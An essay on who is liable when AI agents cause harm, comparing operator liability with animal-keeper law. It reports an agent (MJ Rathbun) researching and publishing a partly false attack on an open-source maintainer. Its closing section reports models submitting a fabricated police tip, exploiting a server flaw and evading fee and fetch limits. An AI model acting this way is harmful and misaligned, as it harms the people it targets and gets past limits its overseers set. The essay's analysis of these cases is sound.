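# Liability for harm done by AI agents, and the law of kept animals as a model

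## An agent's attack on a volunteer, and who could be sued for it

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), that takes actions such as posting, emailing or running code with little or no human approval of each step. The private law of liability for these agents is still developing, and its central problem is who pays when an agent's action harms somebody and no person ordered it. Animals pose an older version of this problem. A dog can bite someone without being told to, and whether courts hold its keeper liable depends partly on whether the keeper knew the dog was dangerous.

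The problem has become more pressing in the United States because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Experts doubted that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and Congress was drafting bills. A well-documented incident from February 2026 lends some support to that doubt.

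### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which code changes from outsiders to accept. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts on the affair, Shambaugh (2026) describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The project had responded with a rule that any new code must have a human who understands it and vouches for it.

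In February an account under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib through GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. A post on the agent's blog, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), records a first attempt that mechanically replaced all 52 uses of a slow function across 20 files and broke the project's automated build almost at once. A narrower version changed three places. Rathbun's later post *Two Hours of War* (2026) reports that this version cut the operation's running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

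Shambaugh closed the request with a note reserving the task for human contributors. He explained in his second post that the project keeps some easy tasks as practice for new programmers, and that he had spent longer writing up this one than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever wrote it.

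On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. It claimed that Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and prejudice against AI contributors, to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent drew on his record of contributions to the project and on personal information from elsewhere on the web. Some of the post was false. Shambaugh writes that it "presented hallucinated details as truth", using the common term for plausible falsehoods produced by language models. He does not list these details in any of his four posts, so it is hard to tell whether the attack was legally defamatory.

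*Two Hours of War* reads like a work log. Under the label "Research the target", it gives the commands that the agent used to search Shambaugh's history. Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists writing the post, uploading it to GitHub Pages (GitHub's web-hosting service) and commenting on the closed request with a link to the post. The comment, which Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog entry on the incident, included the line "Judge the code, not the coder."

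The agent then posted an apology in the discussion thread and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account of the incident. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

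### Whether anyone ordered it

At the end of those six days, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. An operator is the person or organisation that configures and starts an agent and can stop it. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in his fourth post. The operator described a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not other people's. The operator switched among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

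The operator gave the agent little supervision. They had told it to check GitHub on a schedule, find and fix bugs, and blog often about the work. After that, by their own account, they sent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack and said they had not read it before publication. When the agent sent messages about the hostile reaction, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". Their apology to Shambaugh was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

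The operator also released SOUL.md, the plain text file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. The operator writes this file, and the agent can edit it. MJ Rathbun's version included "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was a crudely worded instruction to be decent and keep private information private. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how mild the file was. It contained no instruction to be malicious and none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. This helps the operator, since such a mild file is weak evidence that anyone expected an attack on a named person. But the file also contained instructions for an agent with its own blog to push back against people and never yield when right, which counts against the operator.

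Shambaugh puts odds on three explanations, giving 75% to the agent having written the attack without instruction or approval. GitHub records show that the agent was active day and night, at regular intervals, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into that stretch. Two posts of about a thousand words each appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. Their style was typical of machine text, while the operator's later statement had spelling errors and a different kind of apostrophe. A troll would probably not have apologised or stopped at one victim.

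Within that 75%, he leaves open how the file became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, in which case he regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy. Or the agent may have gradually made it combative through its own edits. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech first appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20%. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point during the 59 hours, and waited six days before commenting anonymously. The operator also stood to gain publicity and possibly money. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent. He assigns the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human was posing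 as an AI. No attack of this type had happened before, and researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as bots.

These are one careful victim's judgements, and the evidence for them is uneven. The rhythm, speed and style of the activity are fairly good evidence that software wrote and posted the text, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked it to, since a five-word message could have prompted all of it. The case for autonomy therefore relies on the lack of an obvious motive, the apology and the operator's word.

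Nobody can check the operator's statement. Posting it on the agent's blog showed only that the operator controlled the agent's accounts. The operator may have made up the personality file, and the public has no record of the messages between operator and agent. A court could order the operator to hand over such records, but a claimant would first have to find the operator.

The precise degree of autonomy matters a great deal for liability, though Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. Someone who orders an attack, or types it out under a machine's name, has acted deliberately, and existing law can treat the software as that person's tool. The harder case is the one Shambaugh considers most likely, in which a person built and released the agent but never chose the harm it did.

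### The possible defendants

The obvious person to sue is MJ Rathbun's operator, who chose the task, supplied the accounts, waived review and could have ended the run at any time. Shambaugh accepts that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it. But before the operator appeared, he wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent runs on, because nobody has to identify themselves to set one up. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability may work where a company plainly ran the agent but does not reach agents with no owner.

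Another possible defendant, besides the operator, is the developer, the company that trained the model the agent runs on. This agent used models from several developers. Shambaugh publicly asked which model it was using, but his posts never identify the one that produced the attack. A developer that served only some of the agent's requests would also have had difficulty telling what the agent was doing.

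The developer of the agent software is a separate party. A model only produces text, and another program must connect it to tools, accounts and a schedule. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a personal assistant for chores such as managing calendars and summarising email, according to *Agents Unleashed*. The program runs on the user's machine, works with any language model and stores its data locally, with no central server between user and agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Because of that design, the developer cannot turn off somebody else's agent.

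GitHub hosted the discussion thread and, through GitHub Pages, the agent's attack. Unlike Steinberger, a host can take down a post or close an account, but Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record of what had happened.

A claimant does not have to choose just one of these. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a study of liability for agents, uses the attack on Shambaugh as one of its four test cases. Yao stresses that courts have long had ways to divide responsibility among several defendants. In Yao's view, the obstacle is that there is no principled method for working out which part of the harm came from whom when the operator did not fully choose the agent's path and the developer did not specifically foresee it.

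The rules of open-source projects do not fill the gap. Matplotlib had a policy that covered MJ Rathbun, but *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found that, of the six projects it compared, only matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM address agents acting alone. The other four place responsibility on "the contributor", which is little help when an agent contributed on its own. The incident prompted a proposal to amend the policy of SymPy, a mathematics library, but the proposal failed, and the question was still open in May.

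MJ Rathbun cannot be a defendant, because it is an AI agent and only a legal person can be one. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, owe duties and appear in court. The agent also has no assets, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing.

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reasoned in a similar way about a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity, which Amazon wanted to keep off its site. Techdirt, the technology-policy site Masnick and Moody write for, quotes the court's finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court was interpreting the word "whoever" in a federal anti-hacking statute, so the ruling does not settle who pays for other kinds of harm. The court identified the user as the person behind the assistant's actions. That is easy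 to do when a user asks an assistant to buy something, but according to the operator, nobody asked for an attack on Shambaugh.

### What a claimant would have to prove

Some writers conclude that nobody is responsible in such a case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the incident and describes a "responsibility gap" in which the agent is not a legal person, the developer did not foresee the conduct and the user did not intend it. But that argument concerns crime, where guilt usually depends on a state of mind. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds 17 of its 20 conditions for unaccountability in the incident, among them that the sequence from code request to attack ran too fast for any human to intervene. This is less persuasive, because the operator had given up oversight in advance by telling the agent not to ask, and then had six days to intervene.

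Private law is more useful here, because it does not always require intention. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue the wrongdoer. The victim, rather than the state, brings the claim, and normally has to show only that the facts are more likely than not. Defamation and trespass are both torts.

The usual remedy is damages, money that the court orders the defendant to pay, mainly to compensate for the victim's loss. In some cases US courts add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Shambaugh's loss would be hard to price. He called the attack ineffectual in his first post and effective in his second, and he describes hours spent on a public reply but no lost job or income.

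Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Much of the argument in a claim against MJ Rathbun's operator would be about whether a reasonable person would let an agent publish posts about named individuals without reading them first.

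Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. The claimant must still prove that the defendant's animal, product or activity caused the harm, and that the rule covers that kind of harm. The defendant can still raise some defences, but an operator could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken good precautions.

Yao notes that a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence to any of these claims. The statute does not settle who should pay, or in which cases.

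The question is whether an operator should be liable for an act that nobody ordered, and on what condition. If liability requires an order, Shambaugh has no claim on the most likely version of events. If there is no condition, the owner of a calendar assistant has the same liability as someone who lets a belligerent agent blog about strangers. In negligence, the claimant must prove what a careful operator does, which is difficult when hardly anyone has experience of operating agents. Under the law of kept animals, the keeper of an ordinary animal is liable if they knew that particular animal was dangerous. By that test, the operator's liability for the attack of 11 February is doubtful, but liability for a second attack in the following six days would have been much easier to establish.

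## How the law holds keepers liable for animals

The idea that people should be more liable for an animal with a history of causing harm is at least as old as the Book of Exodus. Under Exodus 21, if an ox gores a person to death, the community must stone the ox, but its owner goes unpunished. If the ox had a habit of goring, and its owner had been warned but failed to pen it in, the owner must die as well or pay a ransom. If an ox kills a neighbour's ox, the two owners normally sell the live animal and split both the price and the carcass. But if the ox was known to have a habit of goring, its owner must make good the whole loss.

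The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about AD 200, built a general scheme on these verses. The owner of an ox with no record paid for half the damage, and the victim could collect only out of the value of the ox itself. The owner of a forewarned ox paid for all the damage, from any property they had. An ox became forewarned after three witnessed gorings. The record also had to match the harm, so an ox known for goring other oxen did not count as forewarned if it gored a person. Lions, bears, wolves, leopards and snakes counted as forewarned from the start.

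Under Roman law, the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage could either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. This rule went back to the Twelve Tables, a code of about 450 BC. It applied regardless of what the owner knew about the animal, but surrender capped the loss at what the animal was worth. Modern English and American law has neither the Roman cap nor the rabbis' half payment. It looks much more like the Mishnah in distinguishing animals with a known record from those without one, and in treating wild beasts separately.

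### Wild animals, domestic animals and what the keeper knew

A keeper, usually the animal's owner or possessor, can be liable under ordinary tort law. In English law, inciting an animal to attack somebody is a trespass, and careless handling can be negligence (Mulheron, 2016, *Liability for animals*). The common law, the judge-made law that England and the United States share, added strict liability. This doctrine is called scienter, Latin for "knowingly", because it depends on what the keeper knew.

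Two Victorian cases show how keepers could be liable without being careless. In May v Burdett (1846), a woman bitten by a monkey alleged that its keeper knew it tended to bite, but did not allege carelessness. The court held that she did not need to. The wrong lay in keeping such an animal after learning what it was like, so the keeper was liable even if the animal was well secured. In Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co (1890), an elephant on show attacked a man, and the jury found that the exhibitors did not know it was dangerous. The Court of Appeal still held them liable, because elephants as a class are dangerous to people and whoever keeps one takes the risk. In effect, the law presumes that the keeper of a wild animal knows it is dangerous, and does not let the keeper prove otherwise.

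For a domestic animal, the claimant had to prove that this particular animal had a dangerous propensity, meaning a tendency to do the kind of harm it did, and that the keeper actually knew of it. That knowledge could come second-hand. Mulheron mentions a father whose liability rested on what his nine-year-old daughter knew.

An animal's class could therefore decide the case. In McQuaker v Goddard (1940), a camel at a zoo in Regent's Park crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The court treated camels as domestic animals because people use them all over the world to carry loads. The zoo did not know that this camel had ever bitten anyone, so the visitor lost.

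The English Law Commission, the official law-reform body, explained in 1967 why the law should treat a dog known to be vicious like a wild animal. It reasoned that someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian creates a special risk, just as the keeper of a tiger does, while an ordinary dog creates only a risk that most people accept from each other. But Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, asks whether the American rules have a principled basis, and quotes their drafters' admission that strict liability is a range of specific doctrines with no single rule behind them.

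Those American rules appear in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which is a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The summary does not bind courts, but many adopt its wording. Lewis & Clark Law School's class handout *Strict Liability* reproduces the text. Section 22 of the Restatement makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for "physical harm caused by the wild animal". A wild animal is one from a category that people have not "generally domesticated" and that is "likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury".

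For other animals, Section 23 applies to an owner or possessor who "knows or has reason to know" that the animal "has dangerous tendencies abnormal for the animal's category". Strict liability then covers physical harm only "if the harm ensues from that dangerous tendency". "Reason to know" is wider than the old English test, because a keeper who ignored plain signs cannot rely on ignorance.

Because the rule requires an abnormal tendency, it can exclude an obviously dangerous animal. A breeding bull may well charge a stranger, but charging is ordinary behaviour for a bull. The Restatement's commentary, which the Washington Court of Appeals quotes in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), accepts the common law's generalisation that livestock are not excessively dangerous. It adds that courts might in future consider one sex of a species separately if that sex is unusually dangerous.

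The last condition in section 23, that the harm must come from the known tendency, is a major limit on liability. The South Carolina Bar (2019) explains that a keeper who knows of the tendency is liable despite taking the utmost care, but only for harm that results directly from it. If a dog with a habit of biting trips someone on the stairs, knowing about the biting does not make the keeper liable for the fall. A similar limit applies to wild animals. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of model jury instructions, requires the injury to come from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of the animal or that its possessor has reason to know about. Under that test, a visitor who trips over a sleeping lion would need another basis for suing.

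Strict liability under the domestic-animal rule depends on whether the keeper knew of the animal's tendency, and an earlier bite is only one kind of evidence for that. People often call the rule "one free bite", but a keeper can be liable for a first bite, because growling or snapping may already have shown what the dog was like. A keeper may also escape strict liability for a second bite if nobody told them of the first, or if the first was a reaction to pain and revealed nothing unusual. A careless keeper can be liable even for a first bite, at least where the victim can also sue in negligence.

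### New York allows negligence claims again

For nearly twenty years New York was an exception. In Bard v Jahnke (2006), a breeding bull roaming a dairy barn charged a carpenter who was there to make repairs and had no warning of the bull. The carpenter argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous and that the farmer should have restrained this one. New York's highest court refused to infer that the farmer knew this bull was dangerous just because breeding bulls generally are. It also held that the victim of a domestic animal could not sue its owner in negligence, and could recover only by proving that the owner knew or should have known of that animal's vicious propensities.

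In *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously overruled that ban. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a package to Stephen Goodfellow on his porch when his 70-pound dog slipped past him and bit her shoulder. The bite tore a muscle, and she needed several operations. Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. But two other postal workers swore that over several years it had snarled at them, slammed into the windows and tried to bite them through the glass. They said it made so much noise that anyone at home would have noticed.

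The lower courts dismissed the strict-liability claim because there was no evidence that the owners had been at home on those occasions. The Court of Appeals sent the claim to trial. The court repeated its earlier view that growling, snapping or baring teeth may be enough to raise the question of whether a dog has a vicious propensity, even if it has never bitten anyone. It left a jury to decide whether the owners were telling the truth about their ignorance.

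The court objected to the old rule on negligence mainly because it gave owners little reason to learn their animals' habits. An owner who never looked was less likely to be liable than one who did, unless the signs were strong enough that the owner should have known. The rule had also produced strange distinctions. An owner could be liable for carelessly letting a cow stray onto a road, but not a dog. A veterinary clinic could be liable in negligence for an animal in its care when the animal's owner could not. In one case, a lower court reluctantly rejected the claim of someone struck by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy street.

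Most other states had long taken the opposite view, and by 2015 about 36 of them expressly recognised negligence as a separate ground for suing over harm by animals. A New York claimant can now plead strict liability, negligence or both. The Court of Appeals did not decide whether Goodfellow had been careless at the door, because the lower courts had never considered the question.

### Section 2 of the English Animals Act

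Parliament abolished scienter in England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*, which was meant to simplify the law. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, regardless of what the keeper knew or how securely the animal was caged.

Under section 6, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown members are normally either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or likely to cause severe damage if they cause any. The reference to the British Islands changes the old test, so a camel's usefulness elsewhere in the world, which spared the zoo from liability in 1940, would no longer make it a domestic animal.

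Every other animal, including dogs, horses and cattle, falls under section 2(2). The claimant must satisfy all of its three paragraphs.

Paragraph (a) requires the damage to be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause "unless restrained", or of a kind that "was likely to be severe" if the animal did cause it. Courts read "likely" to mean that the damage was reasonably to be expected, even if it was not more probable than not. Even so, a runner lost on this point in Whippey v Jones (2009). A Great Dane weighing twelve and a half stone bounded into him, and he fell and broke his ankle. The dog had never jumped up at anyone before, so the accident had been no more than a possibility.

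The alternative in paragraph (a), severity, is usually easier to prove. The claimant does not have to show that the animal had a bad record, and courts have accepted that a bite from an Alsatian or a bull mastiff is likely to be severe. Courts disagree more about riding accidents. In Turnbull v Warrener (2012), an expert testified that hundreds of people fall off horses every week with nothing worse than soft-tissue injuries, and two of the three judges therefore thought that severe injury was not to be expected.

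Paragraph (b) requires the danger to have come from characteristics "not normally found in animals of the same species", or not normally found in them "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". An individual quirk plainly qualifies, such as the dog's habit in Kite v Napp (1982) of attacking people who were carrying handbags. The effect of the words about particular circumstances is much less clear, and most of the litigation has been about them.

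Paragraph (c) requires the keeper to have known of those characteristics. The knowledge of an employee who was in charge of the animal at the time also counts, as does that of a child under sixteen in the household who is also a keeper of the animal. The Court of Appeal held in Welsh v Stokes (2007) that the paragraph requires actual knowledge. In this respect the English Act is narrower than New York law, under which it is enough that the owner should have known.

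### Mirvahedy v Henley and the frightened horse

The dispute over paragraph (b) reached the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon, though nobody ever discovered what it was. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden fence and ran almost a mile along a minor road to a dual carriageway, where one of them crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the horses' owners, the Henleys, had not been negligent.

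These horses were normal. Any horse will flee if something scares it badly enough, and the Henleys knew that. The case therefore depended on whether a keeper is strictly liable when an animal does what any member of its species would do in the same situation.

On the narrower reading, the claimant must still show that the animal was abnormal. The words about particular circumstances only stop the keeper from arguing that a trait is normal because other animals display it occasionally. A dog that bites everybody is still abnormal, even though ordinary bitches bite to protect their pups. On the wider reading, those words create a separate ground of liability. Horses do not normally bolt through fences, but they do when terrified, and it is enough that the behaviour is normal in that particular circumstance. The Lords chose the wider reading by three votes to two, so Mirvahedy won.

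Lord Nicholls, in the majority, accepted that there were respectable policy arguments on each side. One is that people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. The other is that the ordinary risks of common animals are part of the "normal give and take of life". He thought that Parliament had already chosen between them, and that the judges only had to work out its choice from the wording. The case was difficult because the wording did not make that choice clear.

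The decision also weakened the knowledge requirement. If the relevant characteristic belongs to the whole species, the keeper needs to know only about the species. The history of the particular animal, on which scienter had depended, no longer matters. In Welsh v Stokes, a docile horse that had never reared before reared and fell on the trainee riding it. The stable's owners, as experienced keepers, knew that any such horse could rear, and that knowledge satisfied paragraph (c).

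Lord Scott, dissenting in *Mirvahedy*, would have limited strict liability to abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew about, and left normal behaviour to negligence. He also noticed the perverse result that a novice who knows nothing about horses can escape liability for the same accident that makes an expert liable. This seems a fair criticism, and it is close to the New York court's complaint about *Bard*, that a rule based on knowledge can reward ignorance.

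The Court of Appeal limited this liability in *Clark v Bowlt* (2006), where a horse moved off a grass verge into the side of a passing car. The trial judge had held the rider liable because a 600-pound horse could be expected to do severe damage, and because horses sometimes do not go where they are directed. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. If the damage is severe because of the horse's weight, then its weight must also satisfy paragraph (b), and it does not, because horses are always heavy. Lord Justice Sedley objected that the claimant's argument would make keepers liable for almost everything their domestic animals did. Lord Nicholls had made a similar point with the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody.

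Claimants can also fail on the evidence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025) reports an unsuccessful claim by a rider who fell from a horse on a training gallop. The judge could find only that the horse had swerved to avoid something it had seen or heard, or thought it had.

Judges have criticised section 2(2) in unusually harsh terms. Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI July 2021* (2021), written by barristers for other lawyers, quotes some of them calling it "oracular and opaque" and "grotesque". According to Mulheron, several appeal judges believe that the Act now imposes far more liability than Parliament intended. Two bills had been proposed by 2009, when the government consulted on amending the Act, but none of these efforts succeeded.

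### Rules that do not depend on knowledge

German law does not require the claimant to prove what the keeper knew. Section 833 of the German Civil Code, the *BGB*, makes the keeper liable if an animal kills someone, injures their body or health, or damages property. For a pet, that is all the claimant has to show. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Tort claims based on animal attacks in Germany* confirms that a dog's keeper must pay even if the keeper did nothing wrong and the dog had never attacked anyone before.

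In 1908 the German legislature added an exception to strict liability for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, such as a farmer's dairy cows or a shepherd's dog. Their keeper can avoid liability by proving either that they supervised the animal with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care. This resembles negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Pet keepers remain liable however careful they are, which is strange if strict liability is meant to make businesses pay for the risks they create.

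The German rule applies only when the harm results from what MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon* describes as the typical risk of an animal, as when a dog breaks loose and causes a traffic accident. Courts look for the animal's own behaviour, so section 833 does not apply if someone throws a cat at a neighbour.

Many American legislatures have also dropped the knowledge requirement, but usually only for dogs. California's Civil Code makes a dog's owner liable to anyone the dog bites who is in a public place or lawfully in a private one, whether or not the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew of it. That statute covers only bites. The Illinois statute also covers other animals and any kind of attack or injury, but only if the victim did not provoke the animal and was behaving peaceably in a place where they had a right to be.

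New York's statute is narrower still. It makes the owner of a dangerous dog strictly liable only for medical costs. For other losses, such as lost earnings and pain, victims had to rely on the common-law rule in *Bard* until the *Flanders* decision in 2025. LawFuel's *New York's Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability* points out that *Flanders* changed the common law but not the statute.

### Provocation, accepted risk and trespass

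Among the defences in the English Act, section 5 excuses a keeper when the damage is "due wholly to the fault of the person suffering it". The Act has no separate defence for provocation. In Jones v Baldwin (2010), an experienced rider in a competition ring passed too close behind an agitated horse, which kicked out and broke his leg. The court held him wholly at fault. When a claimant is only partly to blame, the court reduces the damages. Section 25 of the Restatement does the same for claims under sections 22 and 23.

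Under section 5, a keeper is also not liable to someone who voluntarily accepted the risk. The claimant must have fully appreciated the danger and gone ahead anyway, so the outcome can depend on what the keeper disclosed. In Freeman v Higher Park Farm (2008), a rider with nearly forty years' experience had asked for a lively horse. The stable's staff told her that her horse sometimes bucked when starting to canter. It bucked, she agreed to canter again, and it threw her. Her claim failed. In Flack v Hudson (2001), the owner knew that her horse panicked at farm machinery but did not tell the woman who exercised it. The horse bolted from a tractor, and the rider died of her injuries. The owner could not use the defence because the rider did not know about the risk.

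Under section 24 of the American Restatement, strict liability does not protect people who come near the animal to gain some benefit from it, so a vet or a groom would normally have to prove negligence.

A trespasser usually has a weaker claim. Under the English Act, the keeper is not liable to a trespasser if the animal was not kept there to guard the premises, or if keeping it there as a guard was not unreasonable. In Cummings v Granger (1977), an untrained Alsatian roaming an East London scrapyard attacked a woman who had entered at night. She knew about the dog, and there was a large warning sign on the gate. Her claim failed even though it met every condition of section 2(2). Section 5 has no exception for cases where a stranger lets the animal out, so a keeper may still have to pay when someone else's mischief defeats their precautions.

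### The kinds of harm covered

Both sections cover only physical harm, which the Restatement defines as damage to the human body, land or tangible property. An award can include compensation for emotional harm that follows from such damage. Someone whom a dog frightens but never touches, or who suffers only a financial loss, would generally need a different claim.

The English Act goes somewhat further, defining damage to include death, injury, disease and "any impairment of physical or mental condition". The animal does not have to touch the victim. In Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus (1957), a case under the old law, a small dog snapped at a circus elephant, which chased it and knocked down a booth with a woman inside. The falling timber seriously injured her, and the circus was liable although the elephant had not attacked her. Mr Justice Devlin said that if someone woke to find an escaped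 tiger on the bed and had a heart attack, the keeper would be liable even if the tiger was amiable.

The English definition is not a closed list, because it only "includes" these harms. Mulheron adds property damage, the resulting financial loss, and compensation for nuisances such as noise and smell. The German list of life, body, health and things is closed. Animals do not make statements about people, so it is unsurprising that none of the three mentions reputation and that the cases in Mulheron's survey concern injuries, damaged property and lost livestock.

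### A dog that lunged once

Suppose a large pet dog lunges at a stranger in the street. Its owner sees this and pulls it back on the lead before it touches anyone. Months later, the owner opens the front door to a courier, and the dog runs out and bites the courier without provocation.

Under section 23 of the Restatement, the courier must prove that the dog had a dangerous tendency abnormal for dogs, and that the owner knew or had reason to know of it. The owner saw the lunge, so the dispute would be over whether it revealed such a tendency. New York's cases on growling and snapping help the courier get to a jury, but one lunge is weak evidence compared with the years of attacks on the windows in *Flanders*. If the jury finds a dangerous tendency, the owner's precautions at the door are irrelevant. Otherwise, the courier can still argue negligence, and the lunge helps show that a reasonable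 owner would have shut the dog away before opening the door. In California, the courier could rely on the dog-bite statute and would not need evidence of the lunge.

An English court would probably hold the owner liable. A bite from a large dog is likely to be severe, which satisfies paragraph (a). For paragraph (b), the courier could argue either that this dog was unusually aggressive towards strangers or that dogs in general may bite when defending their territory. The lunge supports the first argument, and *Mirvahedy* allows the second even without the lunge. An owner who knew of either characteristic satisfies paragraph (c).

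In Germany, the owner of a pet dog is liable for harm it does, whether or not it has lunged at someone before. If the dog guards the owner's business, the owner can try to avoid liability by proving they took reasonable care. An earlier lunge makes this harder to prove, because the owner is then expected to take more care.

The results differ more if the owner never learned of the lunge. Suppose somebody else was walking the dog at the time and kept quiet about it. Under the English Act, the walker's knowledge is enough if the walker was the owner's employee, but not if the walker was a friend. In the friend's case, the courier would need to rely on what the owner knew about dogs generally. In New York, the courier would need other signs from which the owner should have realised that the dog was dangerous. The German pet owner would be liable in either case.

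The kind of injury also matters. If the dog bounds up in high spirits and knocks the courier over, the harm does not come from a tendency to attack, so section 23 does not apply, and neither does California's statute on bites. In England, if the dog had never jumped up at people before, the courier would be in much the same position as the runner whom Hector knocked down. In Germany, the owner would still have to pay.

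## What would count as knowing that an agent is dangerous

Neither the Restatement nor the Animals Act applies to software. A court could hold an agent's operator to the keeper rule only by analogy, and a legislature would have to write a new statute. Either would need to settle whether the agent has a tendency that others of its kind lack and what its operator knew about that tendency, which are fairly simple questions when the case is about a dog.

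### Proposals to borrow the animal rules

In *The First Byte Rule*, Nichols (2023) argues that the liability rules for animals, particularly dogs, should also apply to AI. The title plays on the supposed rule of one free bite. Nichols compares AI systems with dogs because both are non-human intelligences that support people, and thinks the reasons for making an animal's owner liable also apply to AI.

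Nichols expects that applying dog law to AI would let businesses foresee their liability and give courts precedents to use when disputes arrive. The benefit to courts is more convincing, because judges have already decided whether growling is enough to show that an owner knew a dog was dangerous, and whether a child's knowledge counts against a parent. Similar questions will come up about agents. The benefit to businesses is doubtful, because dog law varies so much from place to place and changed in New York as recently as 2025. Dog law also leaves out much of the harm that AI can do. One of Nichols's examples is a customer-service bot that misleads a consumer, but a consumer who only loses money could not recover under section 23 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm.

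*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is mainly about criminal law, but a short passage proposes adapting the Animals Act into a statute on agents. It compares releasing an agent onto the internet to letting a wild animal loose. The user would be the keeper, and the main question would be whether the user knew the agent belonged to a "dangerous species". The paper's examples are an agent with known criminal features, an agent that lacks safeguards, and an open-source model that nobody has red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find its weaknesses). A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm, whatever their state of mind.

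The paper concedes that this test would often depend on foreseeability. If an agent has never done anything dangerous before, its user does not know that it is dangerous and is not liable. If agents misbehave randomly and sporadically, a user will find it hard to know that theirs is dangerous. The paper adds that in many cases the danger "may well be known", which is probably right, but the proposal depends on which cases those are.

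The proposal also conflates two branches of the Act. Under section 2(1), the keeper of a dangerous species is liable regardless of what they knew, so the concession about sporadic misbehaviour would be irrelevant. Knowledge matters only under section 2(2), which covers dogs and other ordinary animals. The drafters of a statute on agents would have to choose between these branches or specify which agents fall under each.

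### Two incidents in July 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip to the police through a form on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip's text from Anthropic's report: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The website contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

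Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

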